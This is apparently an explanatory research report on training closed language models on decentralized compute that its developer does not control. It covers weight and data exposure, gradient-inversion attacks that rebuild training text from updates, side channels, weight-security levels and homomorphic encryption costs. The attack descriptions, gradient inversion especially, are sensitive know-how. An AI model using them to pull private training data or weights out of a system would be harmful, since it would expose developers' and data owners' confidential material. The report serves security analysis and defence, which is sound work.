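# Training Closed AI Models on Untrusted Distributed Compute

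## Why closed models are hard to train on computers one does not control

Decentralized training means training a single AI model on computers that belong to many different parties and communicate over the internet. Companies normally train large language models in data centers they own or rent. Since 2024, several groups have instead pooled machines from companies and volunteers, and the best-known of these projects have put their models online for anyone to download. Decentralized training is harder for a developer that wants to keep its model secret, because training a model on somebody else's computer ordinarily means giving that person the model.

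Closed models are hard to train on untrusted compute, meaning machines whose owners may try to copy or alter what runs on them. Distance between machines does not cause this problem. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how Microsoft and Google are linking their own far-apart data centers so that one training run can span several of them. A model that Google trains this way stays on Google's machines.

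### What a training step involves

A language model turns text into predictions through a long series of multiplications and additions that use learned numbers called weights. A model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 144 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's design can run the model, modify it and pass it on.

Training starts from random weights. In each step, the computer takes a batch of text and has the model predict every next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. A single number, the loss, measures how wrong the predictions were. The computer then works backward through the network to calculate how a slight change in each weight would change the loss. These values, one per weight, form the gradient. A program called the optimizer uses the gradient to nudge each weight in the direction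 that lowers the loss. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times, and both the prediction and the backward calculation use the current weights every time.

The simplest way to share this work among sites is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. The sites then average their gradients, so that every copy receives the same update and stays identical. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) names memory as the method's main drawback, since each participant needs room for the whole model and the optimizer state. The method also gives every participant the whole model, which is a problem for a developer who wants to keep it secret.

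Ordinary data parallelism is also impractical over the internet because the sites exchange a full gradient after every step. Epoch AI calculated that one exchange for a model of 671 billion weights would take about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The whole run would take 5,000 years.

Low-communication training gets around this. In the best-known version, DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, all sites start a round with the same weights θ. Site r takes some number H of steps alone and arrives at its own weights θᵣ. It sends out only the difference, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, called a pseudo-gradient because it plays the role of a gradient for the round as a whole. The sites average these differences and update the shared model:

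θ(new) = θ − α × (average of all Δᵣ)

where α sets how far the shared model moves. With H = 500 the sites communicate 500 times less often, and the DiLoCo team found only a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of sites, however. By Epoch AI's reading of later experiments, going from one site to eight costs about as much as giving up a third of the training compute, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites implies a run needing six times the compute of a centralized one.

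Compression shrinks the messages further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site took 30 steps alone, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This cut each group of 4,096 numbers from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Each site saved most of what it left out and added it to its next update, so most of the omitted information was only delayed. The sites alternated 20 minutes of computing with about 70 seconds of communication, which kept their processors busy 94.5% of the time. The earlier INTELLECT-1 run, with a model a seventh the size, reached about 82%.

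Every contributor still has the complete, current model on its own disk or in memory, because every site applies the same average to the same weights at the end of each round. In Covenant-72B, the updates were kept in cloud storage whose location all participants could see. A contributor that dropped out could have kept its copy of the weights current by applying later updates for as long as it could download them.

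Some projects split the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a few consecutive layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers. A contributor then needs far less memory and holds only a slice of the weights, but that slice is in usable form. Snewin explains in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that a machine joining the company's Node-0 run partway through had to download the current weights of its layers from a machine already in the run.

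Reinforcement learning, the later phase of training in which a model practices on problems and learns from its scored attempts, also puts weights on contributors' machines. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which requires running the model. In the INTELLECT-2 run, more than 800 machines did this. They could use a version of the model a few steps out of date, which eases the demands on the network, but contributors to a closed model's training would still hold a slightly old copy of it.

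### Where decentralized training stands in late 2026

Covenant-72B is the largest completed pretraining run of this kind by compute. (Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model learns from raw text.) Covenant AI ran it over Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 distinct participants contributed, with a cap of 20 in any one round and an average of 16.9, and each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. Lidin and colleagues report a score of 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. The result is a real achievement for the training method, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and is a low bar for a new model. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue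 of a newsletter on AI research, describes Covenant-72B as a standard model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks somewhat old-fashioned now.

The company Prime Intellect produced the other well-known series. INTELLECT-1 was a pretraining run for a model with 10 billion weights, using one trillion tokens and up to 14 sites. INTELLECT-2 applied reinforcement learning to an existing model with 32 billion weights. For INTELLECT-3, a larger post-training run, Prime Intellect went back to centralized training.

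By number of weights the record belongs to Orion-100B, which Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents as a test of the system and not as a finished model. It split 100 billion weights across 16 pipeline stages, with three copies of each, on 48 rented processors in five American data centers, and stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B saw. Opening the system to untrusted contributors is still on the project's list of future work. (The company 0G cites a 107-billion-weight test of another method, DiLoCoX, but that ran for 4,000 steps over a simulated network.)

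| Run | Weights | Tokens | Contributors | Approximate compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 sites, approved in advance | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | approved in advance | 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | at least 70 in all, open to anyone | 5 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 processors rented for the test | 7 × 10²⁰ |

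The compute column follows the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per weight per token.

Many more computers can take part when the model is small and split across them. Node-0 trained a model of 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer-grade processors.

Covenant AI later left Bittensor, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that the part of the network it had used planned to continue without it and train a model more than ten times as large. The model that part of the network released in August 2026 was much smaller. According to its model card, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, it has 8.6 billion weights and came out of a 70-day contest. Contestants downloaded the current best model, improved it however they liked, and replaced it if their version predicted text measurably better. The card reports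 a score of 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B's. This training method requires open weights, because contestants have to download the current best model to improve it.

The weights of INTELLECT-1, Consilience, Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I are publicly available on Hugging Face. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* announced a downloadable version of Covenant-72B while training was still under way. Decentralized training worked in these four cases, but the developers had no secret weights to protect.

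In December 2025 Epoch AI put the largest decentralized runs at about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralized ones. Covenant-72B leaves that ratio about the same. It used roughly a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI still lists as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. But Grok 4 may be a misleading comparison. On December 5, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relayed a statement from Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training, and in many cases considerably less. A model within that limit used at most about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's biggest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

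It is unclear whether the gap will close. Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against five-fold at the frontier, and that the two would meet in about five and a half years if both trends held. It doubted that the trends would hold, mainly because decentralized projects would struggle to gather enough machines. The table also suggests slower growth, since Covenant-72B used less than twice the compute of Consilience, but that is only one pair of runs. The gap in spending is also large. Cruz puts the cost of a Covenant-72B site at about $50 an hour, so a full round of 20 sites cost around $1,000 an hour. Anthropic's computing bill for July through September 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, or some $4.5 million an hour, though that covers serving customers as well as training.

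Epoch AI therefore expects the frontier companies to keep using their own data centers. Smaller developers that cannot afford a large cluster have the most to gain from a pool, and some of them will want to sell access to their models without giving the models away.

### Who is in the pool

How much a developer risks depends on how it admits contributors, and there are three arrangements to keep apart.

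A pool may be open to anyone. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, the paper on Gauntlet, describes a run with no control over who registers or what hardware they use. Gauntlet, the system that managed contributors in Covenant-72B, checks the quality of their work. It tests whether an update lowers the loss, and whether it helps more on the text assigned to that contributor than on other text, which exposes contributors who copy a neighbor's update or skip the work. Tests of this kind can't catch a contributor that saves the weights to a second disk, because it sends in exactly the same update as an honest one. Node-0 had a component that authorized machines to join and a check on the integrity of their code, but Snewin calls that verification weak, and it too was meant to guard against bad gradients.

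A pool may instead be open to anyone with attested hardware. Each machine must first produce a remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement that identifies the device and its software to a distant party. The developer then has to trust the chip and its manufacturer, but does not need to know who owns the machine.

The developer can also admit only vetted participants, whom it knows by name and can hold to a contract. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience both limited participation to an approved list, but their weights are public, so neither run tested whether vetting participants can keep a model's weights secret.

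### The argument against training a closed model this way

A closed model is one whose developer intends that no outsider ever obtain the weights. The case against training such a model in a pool has four premises:

1. A machine that trains a model must hold the weights, or a usable part of them, in readable form.
2. Whoever owns a machine can read what it holds.
3. In an untrusted pool, some owner will copy the weights.
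4. A closed model must not be copied.

If all four premises are true, a developer cannot train a closed model on untrusted compute. Anyone who thinks it is possible has to say which premise they reject.

Machines that train a model on ordinary hardware with ordinary software must hold all or a usable part of its weights in readable form. The processor multiplies activations by weights, and both sit in its memory as plain numbers. In pipeline parallelism, no contributor has the whole model, but contributors who hold different slices could combine them.

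The owner of a computer can read a model being trained on it through ordinary control of the machine. The owner chooses the operating system, can copy memory and disks, and can open the case and attach equipment to the circuit board. Training software cannot prevent this, because it has only as much privacy as the owner allows.

The more contributors a training run has, the more likely it is that at least one will copy the weights. If each contributor independently has a 1% chance of making a copy, the chance of at least one copy is 13% with 14 contributors, 51% with 70, and nearly 100% with 1,700. An open pool is riskier than this calculation suggests, because people can join in order to steal the weights. Anyone who wanted Covenant-72B's weights during the run could have rented a suitable machine for about $50 an hour and joined. The developer would not even have a reliable list of suspects.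 Lidin and colleagues could count registered identities but not their owners, since identities on Bittensor can change hands, and they give their figure of 70 as a minimum. The developer cannot recall even one copy, and whoever has it can make more.

The ban on copying is a requirement that the developer chooses. It also comes in degrees, since a company may care about keeping its weights from a competitor and not expect to stop an intelligence service. (RAND, an American research organization, grades weight protection by attacker, from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5.)

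Each proposed solution rejects a different premise. One rejects the premise that the training machine must hold readable weights. Contributors' machines would instead compute on encrypted values, or on random-looking shares that reveal nothing individually. If the overhead were acceptable, the developer could use a pool open to anyone, because secrecy would no longer depend on the owners' trustworthiness or their hardware.

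In confidential computing, the processor works on readable weights inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the chip meant to keep out even the machine's owner and operator. The developer releases the weights only to machines that pass attestation, which is the reason for building a pool around attested hardware.

Vetting does not stop a computer's owner from reading everything on it. The developer bets that no company on a short list of known ones, with contracts and reputations at stake, will copy the model. In the sum above, that means lowering both the number of contributors and the chance that each one cheats.

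A developer that plans to publish the model can drop the requirement that nobody copy it, as the projects behind Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1 did. A developer might also choose something between open and closed, such as splitting the weights so that no contributor's part is usable alone, or keeping the model closed for some months before releasing it.

The argument covers only the weights, but contributors see more than that. Covenant-72B's participants also downloaded the tokenized training text and ran the code that set the learning rate and every other detail of the run.

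## What contributors can learn about the data, architecture and training recipe

A developer may want to protect its training data and recipe as well as its weights. The data may be private, licensed or expensive to collect. The recipe, meaning the data mixture, hyperparameters, schedule, code and techniques that produce a model, may be better than those of competitors. In an ordinary data-parallel run, contributors get most of this when they join, because their machines need it to train the model.

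### What arrives on a contributor's machine

The client program defines the network layer by layer, along with the loss, the optimizer and the method for compressing updates. A developer can compile the program to make it harder to read, but the machine's owner can still watch every operation the machine performs. A configuration file or a coordinating server supplies the training settings (hyperparameters), such as the batch size, the number of local steps and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights).

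The weights contain some of the same information. Anyone who has them can read off most of the architecture, because their arrays have the dimensions of the network's layers. Access to the weights can also expose some of the innovations behind them, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on keeping AI techniques secret (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

Contributors may also be able to download each other's updates, as they could in Covenant-72B. Each update records how the weights changed during training on text that the recipient may never have seen, and under some conditions an attacker can recover that text from the update.

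Splitting the model across machines limits what each contributor can see. In the design that Quinque and colleagues describe, contributors with the first layers read the dataset and turn it into tokens, while those in the middle handle only activations. Contributors with the last layers need the correct next tokens to compute the loss, so they have the text too. Contributors on the same layer regularly exchange their full weights and optimizer states.

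In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate attempts need the practice problems. If they also score the attempts, they need the grading code.

### Training text sent in the clear

The simplest leak of training data requires no attack, because contributors must receive the text they train on. In Covenant-72B, they received it as token IDs, which anyone with the tokenizer can turn back into text. Based on the average number of participants, a contributor that stayed for the whole run would have handled about 65 billion tokens.

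A much smaller sample would reveal the data mixture. Suppose the shards are random samples and a contributor sorts a million of its documents by type. If computer code makes up 5% of the full dataset, the contributor's estimate will almost certainly fall between 4.9% and 5.1%. A contributor that stays until the end also learns whether the developer changed the mixture during training, for example by saving its best text for last.

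The contributor does not learn how the developer chose the text. The developer can keep the filtering code, the rejected documents and the experiments that led to the mixture private. A competitor could still train on the shard without this information.

A developer could instead send contributors only public text and train on its private text at its own site, which would join the run like any other site. The private text would then be safe only if nobody could reconstruct it from that site's updates.

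### Reconstructing text from updates

Gradient inversion means reconstructing training data from the gradient it produced. Most research on it concerns federated learning, in which organizations such as hospitals and banks train a shared model by sending updates to a central server without sharing their data. The attacker is usually the server's operator, who follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct data from the updates. In a pool where contributors can download each other's updates, any of them can attempt this attack, since they also have the current weights it requires.

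Early attacks treat inversion as an optimization problem. The attacker starts with made-up text x, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts x to bring that gradient closer to the observed gradient g:

x* = the x that minimizes ‖∇L(θ, x) − g‖²

Here ∇L(θ, x) is the gradient of the loss for text x at weights θ. The method works well on images, whose pixel values can change smoothly. Text is harder because there is no small step from one word to another. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes one workaround, an attack called LAMP. It alternates smooth optimization with random search and uses a separate language model to favor plausible text. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) reports that attacks that match gradients this way work on only about one to eight short sequences at a time.

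*DAGER* (2024) turned the problem into a search. Inside each attention layer, the model multiplies a matrix Z, which has one row of d numbers for each token, by a weight matrix W. The gradient for W is

∇W = Zᵀ G

where G holds the error signal for each token. Every column of ∇W is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of Z, which are the vectors for the tokens in the batch. If the batch has T tokens and T is smaller than d, the columns span only a T-dimensional slice of a d-dimensional space. The vector for a token outside the batch will almost never lie in that slice, much as an arrow pointing in a random direction almost never lies flat on a table. The attacker can test the whole vocabulary and keep the tokens that pass.

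In one example, the model was GPT-2 (d = 768) and the batch had 32 sequences with 391 tokens in total. The test cut the possible first tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. Repeating the test at the second layer left exactly the right 32. Vectors at that layer depend on all the preceding tokens in a sequence, so the attacker can rebuild each sentence by adding one token at a time and checking whether the result still passes the test.

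Two attacks from 2026 use the same structure. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) collects a pool of likely tokens, composes candidate sentences from it, and selects the small set whose gradients best add up to the observed one. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pass-or-fail test with a distance that an optimizer can reduce gradually, which makes the attack less sensitive to noise.

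The scores below range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap between the reconstructed text and the original. Li and Li's measure is stricter than the others because it also accounts for word order.

| Attack | Model (weights) | Sequences in batch | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAGER* | GPT-2 (124 million) | 32 | sentences from film reviews | 98 |
| *DAGER* | GPT-2 (124 million) | 64 | sentences from film reviews | 3 |
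| *DAGER* | LLaMA-2 (7 billion) | 128 | sentences from film reviews | over 99 |
| Li and Li | GPT-J (6 billion) | 16 | film reviews of up to 512 tokens | 76 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma-3 (4 billion) | 8 | 16-token passages | 92 |
| Kalikman and colleagues, with noise added to the gradient | Gemma-3 (4 billion) | 8 | 16-token passages | 19 |

Larger models leaked more in these tests because a larger d leaves room for more tokens. On the long film reviews, Li and Li's version of the earlier *DAGER* attack scored only 32.

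### Whether inversion works against a large pretraining run

Covenant-72B's updates differed from those in these experiments in three ways. Each covered far more text, combined 30 local steps, and was heavily compressed. All three differences should make inversion harder, but the evidence is much stronger for the amount of text than for the other two.

The search in *DAGER* works only when the batch has fewer tokens than the model has dimensions, which is why it collapsed on GPT-2 between 32 and 64 sequences. Li and Li recovered some meaningful text beyond this limit, from a batch of 128 film reviews with several times more tokens than GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions. In Covenant-72B, a 20-minute round would cover about 14 million tokens, assuming a contributor's eight processors together sustained 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Models of that size have around 8,000 dimensions, so one update would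 mix more than a thousand times as many tokens as *DAGER*'s search can separate.

When training takes several local steps between updates, an observer sees the starting and final weights but not the weights in between. The update is the sum of the gradients along the way. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that attacks which treat this sum as a single gradient at the starting weights approximate it less well as the number of steps grows. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) describes the same error and a partial fix, in which the attacker looks for a point between the starting and final weights where a single gradient would be nearly parallel to the whole update.

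Tests on small language models suggest that hiding the intermediate weights does not help much. In one *DAGER* experiment, GPT-2 trained on 16 sentences for 10 passes in minibatches of four, or 40 steps in all, and the attack still scored 95. Doubling the number of passes made almost no difference, although raising the learning rate fivefold cut the score to 84. Li and Li also got nearly identical scores for 10 and 20 passes. But the 40-step experiment doesn't show that an attacker could recover 30 steps' worth of new text, because it reused the same 16 sentences, whereas each step of a pretraining run normally uses new text.

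There is little evidence on how well compression protects training data. *SafeLM* (2026) reports that an attacker could recover 42.1% of training labels when each value in an update was cut to one bit, down from 98.7%. But the test used an attack from 2020 and measured category labels and image-style distortion, so it provides little evidence about newer attacks on text. Li and Li expect compression to make their method less effective, and Kalikman and colleagues leave the question to future work. Sending only a small part of each update at a time, as Covenant-72B's sites did, probably makes reconstruction harder, but none of these experiments tested it.

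Rounding the gradients is a weak defense on its own. With batches of four, storing them in 16 bits lowered the score of Kalikman and colleagues' attack only from 99 to about 95. *DAGER*'s score fell to zero in the same comparison, but its original paper reports scores above 99 with 16-bit LLaMA-3 models, so the effect seems to depend on the setup. Adding noise looks more promising. The score of 19 in the table comes from the highest noise level that Kalikman and colleagues tried against their attack. In a separate fine-tuning test, the model tolerated about ten times as much noise before its accuracy suffered, but that test doesn't show whether a long pretraining run would tolerate it too.

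*SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which came out a month before *DAGER*, concluded that practical training conditions limit gradient inversion and that the threat to real systems is small. This still looks right for large pretraining runs, mainly because each update covers so much text. The conclusion is much less reassuring for fine-tuning on confidential documents, where an entire update may come from a few dozen sequences.

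### What sizes and timing give away

Even if a developer hid the code, the text and the values of the weights, an observer could learn a good deal from quantities that are harder to conceal, such as array shapes. The shape of the table that stores a vector for each vocabulary entry gives the vocabulary size and the model's dimension, and counting the repeated blocks gives the number of layers. Homomorphic encryption hides the values in these arrays but leaves their sizes and the sequence of operations public.

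A contributor can estimate the number of weights from memory use. A common setup takes 16 bytes per weight for the weight itself, its gradient and the optimizer state, so a site that fills 1.15 terabytes before it loads any text is probably training about 72 billion weights. Step time depends on how many weights each token passes through. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the weights, so an estimate based on step time would be lower than one based on memory use. A contributor who noticed this mismatch could guess that the model is a mixture of experts.

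Message sizes can also reveal details of the architecture. A compressed update in Covenant-72B was about 2 gigabytes. Someone who could measure the traffic and knew the compression scheme could work out the number of weights from that size. In a pipeline, the size of an uncompressed activation message is the number of tokens times the model's dimension times the bytes per value.

With the optimizers that developers commonly use for language models, the size of each weight update depends mostly on the learning rate and much less on the size of the gradient. An observer who can measure successive updates can therefore trace roughly when the learning rate rises, levels off and falls. The loss curve is another clue, since the loss often drops faster once the learning rate starts to fall.

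These estimates come from arithmetic, and a real system would be messier. A developer could also make them less precise by padding messages and memory to fixed sizes, which would take some extra bandwidth and hardware.

Some of this information leaks from any model on the market. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that outsiders may be able to infer parts of a new architecture from benchmark results, outputs and response times. A subtle training technique can be almost impossible to detect from outside, but decentralized training exposes it to contributors if it has to run on their machines.

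### Why a recipe can be worth as much as a model

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insights* for the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, which includes most of a training recipe but not raw datasets. Someone who steals weights immediately has one working model, while someone who steals a better training method still has to train a model but can use the method for every model they train afterward. One of the report's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A developer that had obtained RLHF before it was published could have made each of its later language models more useful.

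Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Finding a good recipe also adds to the cost of the final training run. DeepSeek put the compute for V3's final run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A contributor that copies the final settings gets much of the benefit of those experiments without paying for them.

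A stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without them could sell it. Weights are useful to anyone who can run them. A well-funded competitor may therefore prefer the recipe, while most other thieves would get more from the weights.

Recipes are also harder to contain. The weights of a large model fill a very large file, while an important technique may fit in a few sentences. It may exist in code, in documents and in several people's heads at once, and any of those people can pass it on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which use the same five grades of attacker as RAND's scale for weights:

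- ISL1, against amateurs, consists mostly of basic security measures.
- ISL2, against professional hackers looking for easy targets, has companies manage staff devices and share sensitive research only with the teams that need it.
- ISL3, against criminal groups and insiders, adds formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements. It also bars personal devices from AI research.
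- ISL4, against most operations by leading state hackers, calls for networks with no outside connection wherever work involves the protected techniques.
- ISL5, against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, requires isolated facilities and cleared staff, and prohibits remote work.

An open pool fails ISL2 for anything in the client program, because anyone can join and read it. A few vetted companies under contract could plausibly meet ISL2, and perhaps ISL3 if the developer managed the machines. ISL4 is hard to reconcile with any training over the internet. Confidential computing could stop the machines' owners from reading the program and the text unless someone breaks the hardware protection, but the machines would still need an outside connection.

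The levels apply only to techniques that a developer decides to protect, and a developer can aim for a higher level for its weights than for its techniques. It could let a pool do conventional pretraining and keep its best post-training methods in its own data center.

### How much of the recipe is secret to begin with

A contributor arguably learns little of value from the recipe. Researchers published the transformer architecture and RLHF, DeepSeek described many of its methods in technical reports, and Lidin and colleagues did the same for Covenant-72B. Unpublished techniques may not stay exclusive for long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, since other developers may discover them independently or find something better. Techniques also spread when staff change jobs, speak at conferences and talk to friends. The experts in the RAND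 study considered leaks through former employees feasible for even the least capable attackers. If a technique will spread anyway, the developer loses little by exposing it to a pool.

This argument is convincing for the standard parts of a recipe. A developer that trains a conventional model with published methods gives away very little by distributing the client program. Its main secret apart from the weights may be the data. The argument is weaker for unpublished work on data selection or post-training. A contributor also gets an exact, working copy of the code during the run, whereas a former employee takes away only what they remember. If a technique is valuable for only a few weeks or months, a competitor would want it most during the run.

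What a contributor sees in a data-parallel run on ordinary, unprotected machines is as follows:

| Secret | What an ordinary contributor sees | What the developer can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The complete current model after every round | Nothing |
| The contributor's own training text | All of it | Rejected documents and filtering code |
| Other contributors' text | Their updates, if the run shares them; attackers have recovered text from small batches, but a large pretraining run is probably much harder | Text that stays at the developer's own site, unless someone can reconstruct it from updates |
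| Data mixture | A close estimate, if shards are random samples | The experiments behind it |
| Architecture | All of it, from the client program and the weights | The reasons for the design and the alternatives that failed |
| Hyperparameters and schedule | The settings for every round it takes part in | Settings for later phases, and the experiments behind all of them |
| Post-training methods | Nothing if the pool does only pretraining; practice problems, and possibly grading code, if it generates attempts for reinforcement learning | Any phase that runs only on the developer's own machines |

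## Training on encrypted data and weights with homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data without decrypting it. A developer could encrypt its weights and training text, send them to contributors and keep the only decryption key. The contributors would train on the encrypted values and produce encrypted weights, which anyone who copied them could not use without the key.

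Researchers have trained neural networks with homomorphic encryption, but only tiny ones. The main obstacle is speed, as current measurements suggest that encrypted training is 300,000 to 150 million times slower than ordinary training on the same kind of chip.

### How computing on encrypted numbers works

Most encrypted machine learning on language models uses CKKS, a scheme that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. It suits neural networks because it handles decimal numbers and its errors are small enough for the networks to tolerate.

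CKKS packs many numbers into one ciphertext. In a typical setup, it turns a list of up to 32,768 numbers into a polynomial m with 65,536 coefficients. It also multiplies the numbers by a large scale factor Δ, so that rounding the coefficients to whole numbers loses little. Each position in the original list is a slot. To encrypt the polynomial, the developer takes a secret key s, a random polynomial a and a small random error e, and computes a pair:

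c₀ = −a·s + Δm + e and c₁ = a

Anyone with the key can compute c₀ + c₁·s, which equals Δm + e, and divide by Δ to get the numbers back almost exactly. Without the key, c₀ and c₁ look random. Their coefficients are remainders modulo a number Q. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which Q is more than 1,400 bits long. One ciphertext then takes up about 24 megabytes, about 360 times as much space as the same numbers stored at two bytes each.

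Adding two ciphertexts part by part adds the numbers in every slot. Multiplication is harder. Expanding (c₀ + c₁s)(c₀′ + c₁′s) gives

c₀c₀′ + (c₀c₁′ + c₁c₀′)s + c₁c₁′s²

and a two-part ciphertext has no place for the s² term. The developer therefore publishes an evaluation key, which contains s² in encrypted form and lets contributors fold that term back into two parts without learning s. This step, called key switching, accounts for much of the cost of encrypted computing.

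CKKS can't directly pick out the number in a single slot, so a contributor has to rotate the whole list to combine numbers from different slots, and each rotation takes another key switch. To compute the dot product of two lists of four numbers, for example, the contributor multiplies them slot by slot to get (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄), adds a copy rotated by two places, and then adds a copy of the result rotated by one place. Every slot now holds p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄. Multiplying matrices takes a great many such steps.

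Each ciphertext also allows only a limited number of multiplications. A product has the scale factor Δ² instead of Δ. The contributor corrects this by dividing by roughly Δ, which also shrinks Q, and Q can shrink only so many times. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses ciphertexts that allow nine multiplications, or levels, before they must be refreshed.

Bootstrapping gives a nearly exhausted ciphertext more levels. The contributor first treats the ciphertext as if it had a large modulus Q again. Decrypting it at this point would give the right message plus an unknown multiple of the old, small modulus. The contributor removes that multiple, without decrypting anything, by evaluating a polynomial that approximates taking a remainder. The new ciphertext holds the same numbers, but bootstrapping uses up some of the levels it restores.

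Rho and colleagues timed these operations on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming processor, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list the results in *FELID*:

| Operation on a ciphertext with 32,768 slots | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Add two ciphertexts | 0.02 |
| Multiply a ciphertext by readable numbers | 0.1 |
| Rotate | 0.49 |
| Multiply two ciphertexts | 0.6 |
| Bootstrap | 60 to 137 |

A chip that multiplies 32,768 pairs of encrypted numbers in 0.6 milliseconds does about 55 million encrypted multiplications a second. It can do on the order of 10¹⁴ ordinary operations a second, so encrypted multiplication is about a million times slower, not counting rotations or bootstrapping.

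### Why training is harder than inference

Most research on encrypted language models covers inference, where a company runs its own model on a customer's encrypted question. The weights are unencrypted and don't change. The largest model in the measurements here is Llama3-8B, with 8 billion weights. Jayashankar and colleagues used it to process a 128-token prompt in 241 seconds on one Nvidia B200, about 12,000 times the 0.02 seconds it took without encryption. Eight B200s cut the encrypted time to 43 seconds.

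Training changes the weights at every step. Once an update depends on encrypted text, the updated weights are encrypted too. The contributor must then multiply two ciphertexts, which is slower than multiplying a ciphertext by readable numbers. Rho and colleagues timed both on matrices of the size found in a small language model. The multiplication took 0.275 seconds with readable weights and 1.259 seconds with encrypted weights, 4.6 times as long.

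The backward pass adds more work because it uses transposed matrices. Suppose a layer computes Y = XW, and G is the gradient for Y. The contributor needs XᵀG to update the weights and GWᵀ to pass the error back to the previous layer. Transposing an unencrypted matrix is little more than reading it in a different order, but in CKKS the contributor has to rearrange slots, which requires rotations and key switches.

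Many steps in training are not additions or multiplications at all, so the developer has to replace them with polynomials. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, needs an exponential, a maximum and a division. Rho and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian kernel, which scores two tokens by the distance between their vectors and needs only the exponential. They approximated that as

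exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ)

which takes k squarings. The approximation is accurate down to about x = −2ᵏ, so covering inputs down to −1,024 takes ten squarings, more than the nine levels available between bootstraps. The Gaussian kernel was still six times faster than an encrypted softmax.

Optimizers cause similar problems. AdamW, a standard choice for language models, divides each update by √v + ε, where v tracks the recent size of the gradient and ε is a tiny constant. Rho and colleagues used √(v + ε) with a larger ε, because a polynomial cannot easily approximate 1/x when x may be close to zero. Even so, the optimizer took 253 of the 424 seconds of each training step when they updated all the weights.

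These substitutes also change what the model learns. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) notes that encrypted training follows a polynomial approximation of the gradient, and that the longest chain of multiplications largely determines how much computation is needed. According to *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), encrypted training of deep networks remains largely unexplored. Its system takes about 8 seconds per input for inference at best. At that speed, a single forward pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a small standard dataset, would take more than four days.

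### Fine-tuning with readable weights

Work on encrypted transformer training has concentrated on fine-tuning and leaves most of the weights unencrypted. Rho and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction AB, where A and B are thin matrices. Only the correction depends on the customer's data, so A and B are the only weights that need encryption. The large product XW, where X is the layer's input, can use unencrypted weights.

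The model was a two-layer version of BERT, a language model from 2018. One training step on a single 128-token example took 61 seconds on one RTX 4090, compared with 424 seconds for full fine-tuning with softmax. One pass over QNLI, a question-answering dataset, took 202 hours on eight of these GPUs. The average score on six language tasks was 0.662, down from 0.707 with ordinary full fine-tuning. About two-thirds of that drop came from LoRA and the Gaussian kernel and occurred even without encryption.

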